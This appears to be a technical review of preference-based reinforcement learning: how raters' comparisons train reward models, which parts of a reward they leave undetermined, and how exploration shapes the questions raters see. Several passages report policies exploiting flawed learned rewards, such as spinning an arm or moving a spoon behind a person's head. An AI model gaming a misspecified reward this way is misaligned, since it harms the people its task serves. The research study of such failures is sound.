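# How the choice and timing of questions to raters shape reward learning in preference-based reinforcement learning

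## The training loop and the sense in which its queries form a curriculum

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a machine to do a task when nobody can write a formula for doing it well. People watch pairs of short clips of the machine's behaviour and pick the better one. Their answers are used to train a neural network to score behaviour, and the machine practises to raise its score. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled the method up to modern neural networks. With 900 comparisons, gathered in less than an hour, they trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips.

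In reinforcement learning, an *agent* is the program that learns. At each time step it receives an observation from its environment (such as the joint angles of a simulated robot or the screen of a video game) and sends back an action. Its *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions, usually a neural network. In the ordinary setting, the environment also returns a number at each step, the *reward*. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from some step onward, usually with a discount on later ones: $r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$, where $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Three rewards of 1 with $\gamma = 0.9$ give a return of 2.71. Training adjusts the policy to increase its expected return.

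In preference-based reinforcement learning, the environment returns no reward. There may well be a *true reward* that expresses what the raters judging the clips want, but the agent never receives it. The agent instead trains on the output of a *reward model*, a network fitted to the raters' answers.

### Once round the loop

The system of Christiano and colleagues runs three processes at the same time. In the first, the policy acts in the environment while a standard learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more of the reward that the reward model predicts. In the second, the program cuts segments from the resulting behaviour and sends them in pairs to a rater. In the third, it refits the reward model to all the answers received so far as new ones arrive, and the policy's training then uses the updated model.

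A *segment* is a short stretch of observations and actions, here one to two seconds long, and a *query* is a pair of segments shown to a rater. The rater can prefer either segment, call a tie, or decline to compare them. Pairs the rater declines to compare are excluded from the data, and a tie counts as half a vote for each segment.

Contractors took three to five seconds over a typical query, which is very slow compared with a simulator. The robot tasks used 700 queries to a human rater and the Atari games 5,500, so raters gave feedback on less than one per cent of the agent's experience, and the reward model predicted the reward for the rest. Researchers still use this loop. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026), for example, keeps it but takes some preference labels from a model that relates images to a written task description.

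### How an answer becomes a reward

A rater judges whole segments, while the policy needs a reward at every step. The Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 method for turning paired comparisons into scores, bridges the two. It adds up the predicted rewards $\hat r$ over each segment $\sigma$ and converts the two sums into a probability that the rater prefers the first:

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

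Suppose the summed rewards are 3 and 2. Then $e^3 \approx 20.1$ and $e^2 \approx 7.4$, and the predicted preference for the first segment is 20.1 / 27.5, or 0.73. Sums of 103 and 102 would give the same 0.73, because the prediction depends only on the difference between the sums. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

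Fitting the reward model means choosing $\hat r$ to minimise the cross-entropy loss over the $N$ stored answers,

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[\, y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i) \log (1 - p_i) \,\big],$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability that the rater prefers the first segment of pair $i$, and $y_i$ records the actual answer: 1 for the first segment, 0 for the second, one half for a tie. In the worked example the pair adds 0.31 to the loss if the rater chose the first segment and 1.31 if the rater chose the second. The push on the gap between the two sums is proportional to the error in the predicted probability: 0.27 for the expected answer, 0.73 for the surprising one. A query whose answer the model already predicts with confidence therefore changes very little, and much of the work on choosing queries starts from that fact.

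Christiano and colleagues assumed a ten per cent chance that the rater answers at random, since people make mistakes even when the difference is obvious. This lowers the earlier probability of 0.73 to 0.71. They also trained an *ensemble* of three reward models, each on its own random resample of the answers, and trained the policy on the average of their normalised outputs. The program uses the spread between the models' predictions as a rough measure of uncertainty when it picks queries. It draws ten times as many candidate pairs as the rater will see and keeps those on which the models disagree most. This is called *disagreement sampling*, whereas *uniform sampling* picks pairs at random.

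### Which experience the policy learns from

Reinforcement learning algorithms differ in how long they can use experience. An *on-policy* algorithm learns from what the current policy has just done, then discards that experience. An *off-policy* algorithm can also learn from what older versions of the policy did, which it stores in a *replay buffer*. Christiano and colleagues chose on-policy methods because they tolerate a reward that keeps shifting as the reward model changes, but these methods need a great deal of fresh experience.

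*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) switched to an off-policy algorithm, soft actor-critic. Each step stored in its replay buffer carries the reward that the reward model assigned at the time, which becomes outdated when the model is next refit. PEBBLE therefore *relabels* the buffer, recomputing all its stored rewards whenever the reward model changes.

Most later methods modify one step of the PEBBLE procedure. Before any query, the agent spends a period of *pre-exploration* seeking out varied states without a task reward. During training, the policy acts, adds its new experience to the buffer and trains on random samples from it. Every *K* iterations, the program picks *M* pairs of segments, asks raters to compare them, refits the reward model and relabels the buffer. An engineer has to choose the length of the pre-exploration, the rule for picking pairs, and the values of *K* and *M*.

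### Scripted raters

Most experiments on query rules replace human raters with a *scripted rater*, a program that has access to the true reward, adds it up over each of the two segments and picks the segment with the larger sum. The program answers immediately, and because the true reward is available, experimenters can measure how much of it the trained agent collects.

The scripted rater is also implausibly good. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for these methods, therefore gives scripted raters some human failings. One version chooses at random, with probabilities set by the Bradley–Terry formula. If the true rewards of two segments sum to 3 and 2, it prefers the better segment only 73 per cent of the time. Another version gives the wrong answer one time in ten. Others decline to compare two poor segments, call near-equal segments a tie, or give more weight to the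 end of the clip. Each version has a single failing, which isolates that failing's effect but means that no version fully represents a human rater.

Christiano and colleagues found that on most Atari games, human answers worked about as well as the same number of scripted answers or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40 per cent fewer scripted answers. One possible reason they list is that contractors worked at an uneven rate, which can concentrate the labels in narrow parts of the state space. Experiments that rely on a scripted rater leave this effect out, because a scripted rater never falls behind.

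### From a loop to a curriculum

In machine learning, a *curriculum* is a deliberate ordering of training material. *Curriculum Learning* (Soviany, Ionescu and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual form, in which samples are ordered from easy to hard instead of being shuffled randomly. *When Do Curricula Work?* (Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur, 2020) divides a curriculum into a scoring function that rates the difficulty of each example, a pacing function that sets how much of the data is in use at each step, and a direction, either easy first or hard first. In reinforcement learning, a curriculum more often orders whole tasks, as when a child learns chess by starting on a small board with only pawns. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Narvekar, Peng and colleagues, 2020) defines the term broadly enough to include ordering single pieces of experience from one task.

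Preference learning can have a deliberate curriculum of this kind. *Curriculum-RLAIF* (2025) starts training reward models for language models on pairs of responses built to contrast clearly and ends with random pairs, which are harder to tell apart. The standard loop has no deliberate curriculum, but the order of its queries is still far from random.

The *implicit curriculum* is the distribution over labelled pairs of behaviour as it changes during training. It results from three filters, which are exploration, selection and timing, and nobody designed it as a sequence of lessons.

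- **What behaviour exists.** Raters can compare only what the agent has done. An untrained policy makes a walking robot twitch and fall, so without pre-exploration the first answers mostly rank ways of falling.
- **Which pairs the program picks.** The rule can favour behaviour that the policy has left behind. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tracked the segments that uniform and disagreement sampling chose in PEBBLE. They typically lay outside the current policy's *visitation distribution*, that is, how often it reaches each state and action.
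- **When the program asks.** The *feedback budget* fixes the total number of queries, and the *feedback schedule* spreads them over training. Christiano and colleagues let the rate fall as training went on, so that after twice as many time steps raters answered about half as many queries per unit of time. A query spent early falls on different behaviour from one spent late.

A rough formula puts the filters together. Let $b_t$ be the distribution of segments available at feedback session $t$, $s_t$ the weight that the selection rule gives to a pair, and $n_t$ the number of queries in that session. The labelled data then resemble a draw from

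$$\sum_t n_t\, p_t(\sigma^1,\sigma^2), \qquad p_t(\sigma^1,\sigma^2) \propto s_t(\sigma^1,\sigma^2)\, b_t(\sigma^1)\, b_t(\sigma^2).$$

Because the filters multiply, behaviour with $b_t = 0$ never reaches a rater, whatever the selection rule. Rare behaviour is also compared with itself less often than its share of segments suggests. Suppose one stored segment in ten shows the robot upright. Under uniform sampling, only one pair in a hundred shows two upright segments, so about seven of 700 queries compare one way of standing or walking with another. About 567 compare two segments in which the robot is down.

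After each refit of the reward model, relabelling changes the reward on every stored step, so the raters' answers also affect the rewards for experience that no rater judged. Where there are few labels, those rewards are extrapolated.

### Whether "curriculum" is the right word

Calling the queries a curriculum is an interpretation, not standard usage. Christiano and colleagues present their query rules as ways to save raters' time and keep the reward model up to date. PEBBLE comes closer, because Lee and colleagues liken the rater to a good teacher who gives "increasingly advanced instructions as needed", but nothing in their algorithm measures how advanced a query is. The survey by Narvekar and colleagues gives the interpretation some support. Its definition of a curriculum allows orderings of single samples, and it notes that some methods, such as self-play, fit the definition without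 being called curricula. But the definition also requires that a curriculum be intended to speed up or improve learning, and although each filter in the preference loop has such a purpose, the sequence of queries they jointly produce does not.

The phrase "implicit curriculum" already has other uses. The nearest to the one here is in *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), a method that replays an agent's past attempts as though it had been aiming at other goals. The replayed goals shift, without anyone arranging it, from ones a random agent can reach to harder ones. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, attributes this curriculum to the reshaped training data, since the method does not change how goals are chosen. Queries form a curriculum in a similar way. Wu and colleagues instead use the phrase for the order in which a network comes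 to classify images correctly under ordinary shuffled training, and *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) uses it for the stable order in which language models acquire skills. Kim and Choi (2026), in *To Go Far, Go Together*, describe a curriculum in preference-based reinforcement learning, but its items are the reward models of different users, which their method optimises roughly from easier to harder.

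Wu and colleagues trained over 25,000 image classifiers and found that on standard benchmarks an easy-to-hard order did no better than a random one. This seems to count against caring about order, but their set of images was fixed before training began, whereas in the preference loop an early answer changes which clips will exist later. Order did help their classifiers when training time was short or labels were noisy, which is suggestive, though no more than that, because preference learning has few labels and fallible raters.

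### The circularity

The policy produces the clips that train the reward model, which in turn trains the policy. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes how features of behaviour that the reward model overrates become more common in the feedback data, because the policy is trained to produce them, while features that it underrates disappear. Overrating should therefore be easier to correct, since raters still see the behaviour in clips and can mark it down. They would lose the chance to correct underrating once the behaviour stopped appearing, unless exploration or old segments in the buffer brought it back.

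Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, object that the usual loop, PEBBLE included, ignores this dependence when it refits the reward model: it treats the answers as a given set of data. They write the problem on two levels instead,

$$\max_\nu\; \mathbb{E}_{\sigma^1,\sigma^2 \sim \pi^*(\nu)}\big[\log \hat P_\nu(\text{the rater's answer})\big],$$

where $\nu$ stands for the parameters of the reward model and $\pi^*(\nu)$ for the policy that is optimal under it. The parameters appear twice, once in the prediction and once in the source of the clips. Ordinary refitting follows only the first. The full gradient has a further term for how the policy's behaviour, and so the data, would shift if the reward changed. On simulated control tasks their algorithm cut the number of samples needed by up to 63 per cent. That is the best case, and the derivation assumes a single optimal policy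 for each reward, which deep networks do not guarantee.

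## What a set of comparisons determines about the reward and what it leaves open

Raters' answers affect the reward model only through the difference in reward between the two segments compared. Some properties of the true reward cancel out of every such difference, so no number of answers can reveal them. Other properties remain undetermined only because no rater has made the comparison that would reveal them. A state is *under-constrained* if its learned reward could change a lot without contradicting any answer collected so far.

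### What cancels between two segments

Comparisons between segments of equal length leave the zero point of the reward open. For example, adding 5 to the reward of every step raises the total for every 25-step segment by 125, so no predicted preference changes. Christiano and colleagues set the zero point by convention, shifting the learned rewards to a mean of zero. They also rescale the rewards to a fixed spread.

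The choice of constant is harmless if every episode lasts equally long, because the constant then adds the same amount to every policy's return. It matters if the agent can end an episode early. The best policy ends the episode as soon as possible if the reward is −1 per step, but prolongs it as much as possible if the reward is +1. Yet both rewards predict a tie between any two segments of equal length. Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length episodes from their tasks, but they did so because ending an episode when the robot falls reveals information about the task.

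Absolute judgements can fix the reward's zero point. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies language-model rewards that have a mean and a spread for each response. Preferences stay the same if all the means shift by the same amount, or if the means and spreads are rescaled together. Adding data on how likely each response is to clear two fixed quality thresholds removes both ambiguities.

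### What unlimited answers would settle

A reward is *partially identifiable* when several reward functions fit the data equally well, even with infinite data. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) identified which changes to a reward leave each kind of data unchanged.

In Skalse and colleagues' most favourable case for comparisons, a rater follows the Bradley–Terry formula and compares every possible stretch of behaviour, of any length, many times. The answers determine the reward of every transition that can occur in the environment. They also determine the reward's zero point, because the rater can compare a single step with an empty segment. The standard loop never includes this comparison, and Skalse and colleagues leave the effect of length limits to future work.

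Comparisons of whole trajectories, each running from a starting state onward, determine less. They cannot reveal *potential shaping*, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ is some function of the state. Over an endless trajectory, the added terms cancel in the discounted sum and leave only $-\Phi(s_0)$, which doesn't affect comparisons if $\Phi$ has the same value at every starting state. This ambiguity is harmless because shaping never changes which policies are optimal. Comparisons of short segments would reveal the shaping, because the sum over $n$ steps also includes $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)$, which depends on the segment's final state.

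A rater's mistakes carry information about the size of reward differences. If the rater prefers one segment 73 per cent of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula implies a gap of 1 between the summed rewards, and 88 per cent implies a gap of 2. A rater who never errs reveals only which segment is better. Suppose such a rater's answers show that one outcome is worth nothing, a second is better and a third is better still. Values of 0, 1 and 3 fit these answers, and so do values of 0, 1 and 1.5. An even chance of the best or the worst outcome is worth 1.5 under the first set, which is better than getting the second outcome for certain, but only 0.75 under the second set, which is worse. Longer segments help somewhat, because a rater can then compare two occurrences of the second outcome with one of the third, but the ambiguity remains in some environments. The error-free scripted rater used in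 many experiments therefore provides less information about the size of reward differences than a noisy rater does.

With unlimited Bradley–Terry answers and a fixed environment, Skalse and colleagues find that whatever remains open does not affect the optimal policy. This is reassuring about the method in principle, but it assumes that raters really do answer according to summed reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, doubt that they do. Picture one car speeding towards a wall it has not yet hit, and another that escapes a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher sum of rewards so far, but most people would prefer the second. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge *regret*, the amount by which a segment falls short of optimal behaviour. In an environment without chance, this is

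$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_n)\Big),$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the best return obtainable from state $s$.

"Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions" proves that an unlimited number of preferences based on regret identifies a reward with the same optimal policies as the true reward. Preferences based on summed reward can fail to do so when raters make no errors, when trajectories from the same state can differ in length, or when segments last a single step. In a grid-world task, regret also predicted human raters' choices better than summed reward did. However, instructions may shift what people judge. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to consider only events they saw in the clip, which pushes judgments towards summed reward.

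*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) takes the doubt about raters further by modeling the log-odds of preferring option $i$ to option $j$ as $\beta_{ij}(v_i - v_j) + \eta_{ij}$, where $v$ is the reward, $\beta$ the rater's attention to the pair and $\eta$ a default leaning. For any reward, some set of defaults reproduces the observed answers exactly. This follows almost directly from having one free default per pair, but it shows that comparisons identify a reward only together with assumptions about raters. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) extends the approach of Skalse and colleagues to several objectives, where fitting the reward also becomes harder because the search can stop at a local optimum.

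### The information in a finite set of answers

Real training runs have hundreds or thousands of answers, and these leave much more open. The gaps are easiest to see when the reward is linear in known features, $r(\sigma) = w \cdot \phi(\sigma)$. Here $\phi(\sigma)$ lists the feature totals of a segment, such as the distance moved and the number of steps spent upside down, and $w$ holds their weights. For query $i$, let $x_i = \phi(\sigma_i^1) - \phi(\sigma_i^2)$ be the difference in features and $p_i$ the probability that the rater prefers the first segment. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, give the information matrix as

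$$\mathcal{I} = \sum_i p_i (1 - p_i)\, x_i x_i^\top .$$

The outer product $x_i x_i^\top$ contains the products of all pairs of entries of $x_i$, and it records which features differed in the query and by how much. The factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ measures how uncertain the answer was. It is 0.25 when both answers are equally likely, 0.20 when one has probability 0.73, and only 0.01 when one has probability 0.99. A query is informative when its segments differ substantially in their features but the rater is almost equally likely to choose either one. With many answers, the inverse of $\mathcal{I}$ approximates the covariance of the fitted weights, so more information means less uncertainty about the weights. Classical experimental design chooses queries to enlarge $\mathcal{I}$.

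Take any direction $v$ in the space of weights. The information along it is

$$v^\top \mathcal{I}\, v = \sum_i p_i (1 - p_i)\,(v \cdot x_i)^2 .$$

No term can be negative, so the sum is zero only if $v \cdot x_i = 0$ in every query. For any $c$, $w$ and $w + cv$ then predict the same probability for every answer. The answers therefore do not constrain $w$ along any eigenvector of $\mathcal{I}$ with eigenvalue zero. For example, a constant reward per step contributes equally to both segments, so its entry in $x_i$ is always zero and including a constant term in the linear model would not change its predictions.

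An eigenvalue slightly above zero leaves the reward nearly as undetermined along its eigenvector as an eigenvalue of zero does. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) derive a region that contains the true weights with high probability. They use a similar matrix that omits the factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ and adds a small constant $\lambda$ along every direction. The region's half-width along an eigenvector is proportional to one over the square root of its eigenvalue. If $\lambda = 1$ and the queries have raised the eigenvalue of one direction to 400, the region is twenty times as wide along a direction that no query touched. More queries of the same sort would narrow the region only along directions that earlier queries had already narrowed.

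*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that if the reward is linear, a fairly small number of graded comparisons can in principle determine the reward of all trajectories. In practice, it adds, nobody knows whether the reward is linear or which comparisons to choose.

Neural networks have no fixed features, so *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) derives the corresponding expression with the gradient of the summed reward with respect to the network's parameters in place of $\phi$. The weighting again goes to zero as the predicted probability of one answer approaches 1. Shen and colleagues instead apply the matrix to the network's last layer and treat the layers below as fixed. This is practical, but those layers were trained on the same answers. If they never learned to distinguish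 an upright robot from an upside-down one, the matrix cannot show that the distinction is missing.

### A robot that no rater has compared upside down

Suppose that a robot should move forward without turning over. Its true reward is the distance moved minus 2 for every step spent upside down, so the true weights are 1 and −2. In the early clips the robot stays upright. Three queries compare segments whose distances differ by 1, 2 and 3, so $x$ is (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0), and

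$$\mathcal{I} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.02 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A hundred times as many queries of this kind would raise the 1.02 to 102 and leave the zeros where they are.

The fitted weight on distance is 1, which is correct. The weight on time upside down is +0.5, left over from the random values with which training began, since no answer has given any reason to change it. Now compare two ways of behaving:

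| Behaviour | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Moves 10, stays upright | 10 | 10 |
| Moves 8, spends 10 steps upside down | 8 + 5 = 13 | 8 − 20 = −12 |

A policy trained on the learned reward will turn the robot over. Regularisation, which pulls unneeded weights towards zero, would help only partly. With a weight of 0, turning over would earn no reward in itself, but the policy would still keep the robot upside down for ten steps to gain one extra unit of distance.

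One query comparing the two behaviours would correct the sign of the second weight. The model gives the upright segment only a 0.05 probability of being chosen, but the rater will almost certainly choose it, so fitting the model to that answer lowers the weight sharply. A weight of +0.1 would already rank the two segments correctly, but it would give the rater's choice a probability of only 0.73, so fitting lowers the weight further, to below zero.

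The query does not determine the size of the weight. A weight of −0.5 already gives the answer a probability of 0.999, and −2 fits barely any better. A closer comparison narrows down the size more, such as moving 10 with one step upside down against moving 8 upright, which are both worth 8 under the true reward. The information matrix shows this difference, but only at the weights where it is computed, so how informative a query appears depends on how wrong the current model is. At the fitted weights, the first query adds 4.5 to the entry for time upside down. At the true weights it would add practically nothing, because the model would already be almost certain of the answer.

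### Four kinds of under-constrained state

A query can correct the sign only if the stored clips include one of the robot upside down, the program selects that clip, and the rater's answer stays in the training data. The clip must also differ in the right way from the one it is paired with.

| Kind of state | In the robot example | What would constrain it |
|---|---|---|
| Never reached | The robot has never turned over | Exploration, followed by a query |
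| Reached but never queried | The buffer holds clips of the robot upside down, but no rater has seen one | Selecting such a clip |
| Queried, but the answer discarded or forgotten | The rater clicked "can't tell", or the answer has dropped out of the training data | A clearer clip, or keeping the answer |
| Queried only where two features vary together | Whenever the robot turned over, it also moved less | A pair in which only one of the two features differs |

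The reward model has no data on states the agent never reached or on states it reached but no rater judged. The two kinds affect the policy very differently. An off-policy agent already trains on every state in its replay buffer, using extrapolated rewards for the ones no rater judged, whereas a state it has never reached doesn't affect it until it gets there.

Answers that are missing or discarded tend to come from particular kinds of state. Christiano and colleagues warned contractors on the pendulum task to expect many "can't tell" answers because the pendulum had left the screen, so the data provide little information about the reward in those states. On Atari, the reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 labels, to give new behaviour enough weight. By the end of a run with 5,500 labels, the oldest 2,500 had dropped out of the training data. The network may retain some of what it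 learned from them, but it is no longer trained to fit them.

Features that vary together are the hardest case to notice, because the states have labels. If redness and size always differ by the same amount, every $x_i$ is a multiple of (1, 1), and the direction (1, −1) has eigenvalue zero. The weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) then fit equally well, and they also score the same on held-out comparisons from the same source.

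### How a network fills the gaps

A reward model assigns a number to every state, including states that no answer bears on. Training adjusts parameters that all states share, so an answer about one clip also changes the reward of states that the network represents similarly. Where there are many answers, they correct one another's effects. Elsewhere, the reward depends on the network's *inductive bias*, which comes from its architecture, starting values and regularisation. Skalse and colleagues conclude that the reward also depends on inductive bias when it is learned in one environment and used in another with very different reachable states. A similar situation arises during training when the policy reaches new kinds of states.

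Many reward models, including the one Christiano and colleagues used for robots, use the leaky ReLU, a piecewise-linear function, between layers. This makes the whole network piecewise linear, so its output eventually has a constant slope along any straight line through the input space. If predicted reward rose with speed in the labelled clips, it may therefore keep rising at speeds no rater has seen. Training a policy to maximize predicted reward is then likely to push it toward those speeds.

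### Causal confusion with 52,326 comparisons

A reward model suffers from *causal confusion* when it relies on features that accompany good behaviour without making it good. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested whether this happens even when labels are plentiful. They generated 324 trajectories of varied quality by replacing between 0 and 100 per cent of an expert policy's actions with random ones, and a scripted rater compared all 52,326 pairs. They trained a reward model on these comparisons, then kept it fixed while they trained a new policy on it for a million steps.

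| Task | Accuracy on unseen pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher: bring the tip of an arm to a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding: bring a spoon of food to a person's mouth | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching: scratch a spot on a person's arm | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

Weak policy training does not explain these failures. In Feeding, the policy trained on the learned reward optimized it well, scoring 277 by that reward against 124 for a policy trained on the true reward. By the true reward, it scored −27 against the other policy's 129.

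Tien and colleagues traced the errors by measuring how the learned reward responds to each input. In Feeding, nearly all trajectories approached the mouth from the front, where the signed distance between spoon and mouth varies together with the absolute distance. The model learned to use the signed distance, so its reward kept rising at almost the same rate after the spoon passed the mouth, when it should have started to fall. Moving the spoon behind the person's head therefore scored even better than feeding them. This example combines two of the four kinds of gap, because the two distances vary together in the labelled data and the data hardly reach states behind the head. In Reacher, the error came from a slight correlation between spinning and reward. The policy spun the arm far faster than in any labelled trajectory, so even a small slope produced a large score.

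More comparisons of the same kind raised success in Feeding from 6 per cent with 780 comparisons to 44 per cent with 7,140 and 60 per cent with 52,326. Success in itch scratching never rose above about 1 per cent. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds helped greatly in Reacher but not in Feeding, where the misleading input was one that the true reward depends on.

Throughout, a reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons poorly predicted how well the resulting policy performed. When a scripted rater skipped pairs in which both trajectories were poor, the reward models were at least as accurate as those trained with an error-free rater, but the policies were far worse. Tien and colleagues also measured the EPIC distance between each learned reward and the true one. In the Feeding task with irrelevant inputs present, the reward learned from a noisy rater was closer to the true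 reward than the one learned from the error-free rater on the labelled behaviour (0.136 against 0.165), but further from it on the behaviour that the trained policies produced (0.164 against 0.130).

Causal confusion does not occur in every task. On the half-cheetah, a running robot, the learned reward was roughly correct with the two larger datasets. The true reward in that task depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the model receives directly as an input. Because the half-cheetah is a standard benchmark for preference learning, results on it may understate the problem.

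Two remedies failed. A penalty for straying from the labelled behaviour made the results worse, because the policy learned to exploit the penalty as well. Tien and colleagues then collected fresh answers in 50 rounds, each comparing ten trajectories from the latest policy with one another and with the old data. Test error stayed very low, but the policies still performed poorly. They describe this experiment as preliminary, but it is evidence against the idea, suggested by the upside-down robot, that one well-placed query is enough. With dozens of inputs, correcting one misleading slope can leave others for the next policy to exploit.

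### More answers or different answers

Later work has looked at whether asking raters for a different kind of answer helps more than asking for more answers. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) built a case in which two features always vary together. A robot arm has to handle the larger of two cubes, and in every query for a given task the larger cube has the same colour. With 1,000 queries, an ordinary reward model for picking up the cube ranked 98 per cent of similar pairs correctly. When the experimenters swapped the colours, its accuracy fell to 54 per cent. The accuracy of a model that worked from camera images fell to 17 per cent, which means it had learned to choose by colour rather than size.

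Varying the number of queries from 200 to 2,000 per task made little difference to ordinary models, but training on contrasting tasks made a larger one. When one model learned four tasks together, two with a large red cube and two with a large blue one, accuracy on the swapped picking task rose from 54 to 71 per cent, and from 17 to 53 per cent with images.

Hwang and colleagues then added a short reason to each answer, such as "the cube is larger". Their method splits the network's representation of a segment into a part that matches the reason and a remainder, and trains the model to explain the preference by the matching part alone. In a two-task version, accuracy after the swap reached 82 per cent, and 91 per cent with 2,000 queries per task. Accuracy was still 78 per cent when only a quarter of the answers came with a reason. The program that supplied the reasons always named the correct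 feature, which real raters may not do. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes the same confusion in reward models for language models, which can score a response on its length or style instead of its quality.

Choosing comparisons more carefully from a fixed set of recorded behaviour has had mixed results. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, designed six grid-world tasks with misleading cues. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water whose ripples settle wherever the agent stops, at the goal or not. Two established rules for choosing informative pairs often did no better than the standard method. A third rule places each new trajectory in a single ranking, so a few answers are enough to order it relative to all the others. This rule had the highest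 average return on most tasks, though with five runs per task the statistical evidence is modest. Differences between the methods came mainly from how many of the five runs produced a reward model that relied on the misleading cue.

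## Exploration before and between queries

Chen and colleagues chose their comparisons from existing recordings. A live agent can produce new behaviour for raters to compare, and how it explores determines which comparisons are possible.

### Why a random policy gives poor first questions

Lee and colleagues point out that an untrained policy visits few kinds of state and does nothing coherent enough for a rater to judge easily, because it acts more or less at random. One reason is that random pushes largely cancel out. If each of the 50 actions in a segment is equally likely to push a joint one unit forwards or backwards, the net push is typically about 7 units (the square root of 50), compared with 50 for steady pushing in one direction. Most clips then show the robot twitching close to where it started.

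Queries that compare nearly identical clips also provide little information. In the linear model of the previous section, a pair of clips that differ by 0.1 in a feature of weight 1 adds about an eightieth as much information as a pair that differ by 1, even though the rater's answer is harder to predict.

People also make more mistakes on such pairs. In *S-EPOA*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) showed people pairs of clips and asked which clip better achieved a stated aim, such as running as fast as possible. The answers agreed with the true reward less often when the two clips were closer in true return.

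### Pre-exploration by state entropy

PEBBLE therefore has the agent explore for 10,000 time steps, roughly ten episodes, before the first query. The agent tries to maximise the *entropy* of the states it visits, $\mathcal{H}(s) = -\mathbb{E}[\log p(s)]$, where $p(s)$ is the density of visits around state $s$. Entropy is high when the agent spreads its visits widely and evenly.

Nobody can compute $p(s)$ directly for a robot with dozens of joint angles and speeds, but the distances between stored states give an estimate. If the $k$-th nearest neighbour of a state lies at distance $R$, then a ball of radius $R$ around the state holds about $k$ of the $N$ stored states. The density there is roughly $k / (N c R^q)$, where $q$ is the number of coordinates and $c$ a constant. Its negative logarithm is $q \log R$ plus terms that are the same for every state. Lee and colleagues drop the constants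 and reward the agent for the distance itself:

$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^{k} \rVert,$$

where $s_t^k$ is the $k$-th nearest neighbour of $s_t$ in the replay buffer. The procedure repeats four steps:

1. The policy takes an action and the environment returns a new state.
2. The program measures the distance from this state to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among all stored states, and computes the reward.
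3. It stores the step and the reward in the buffer.
4. Soft actor-critic trains the policy on random samples from the buffer.

The exploration reward for a state falls as the agent returns to it, because the buffer fills with similar states. When exploration ends, the program keeps both the policy and the buffer. The first clips shown to raters come from this buffer. After the first refit, the program relabels the stored experience, replacing the exploration rewards with learned ones, so the policy can also learn the task from it.

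### What counts as far apart

The distance depends on the units used to measure the state. Suppose a state has two coordinates, the tilt of a robot's body and the speed of one leg joint, and the buffer holds a single state with the robot upright and still. The agent can either turn the robot upside down or keep it upright and swing the leg at 20 radians per second.

| New state | Reward with tilt in radians | Reward with tilt in degrees |
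|---|---|---|
| Upside down, leg still | log 3.14 = 1.14 | log 180 = 5.19 |
| Upright, leg swinging | log 20 = 3.00 | log 20 = 3.00 |

The agent gets more exploration reward for swinging the leg when tilt is measured in radians, but more for turning over when it is measured in degrees, even though the robot's behaviour is the same in both columns. PEBBLE divides the exploration reward by a running estimate of its standard deviation, but this doesn't change which reward is larger, because both rewards in a column are divided by the same number.

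Rescaling every coordinate to the same spread would remove the dependence on units, but every coordinate would then count equally, whether or not the rater cares about it. With 50 coordinates, one that matters to the rater may barely affect the distance. If the other 49 each differ from the nearest neighbour by 1, the distance is 7. Adding a difference of 3 in the tilt raises the distance only to 7.6 and increases the reward by only 0.08. States that are far apart by this measure may therefore look much alike to someone watching the clips.

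Mu and colleagues raise a related objection: maximising state entropy often fails to produce behaviours that raters can tell apart. A policy can pass through many states within each clip and still make any two clips look equally aimless. They replace this phase with *skill discovery*, in which the policy receives an extra input $z$, the skill, and earns

$$r^{\text{int}} = \log q(s \mid z) - \log p(s).$$

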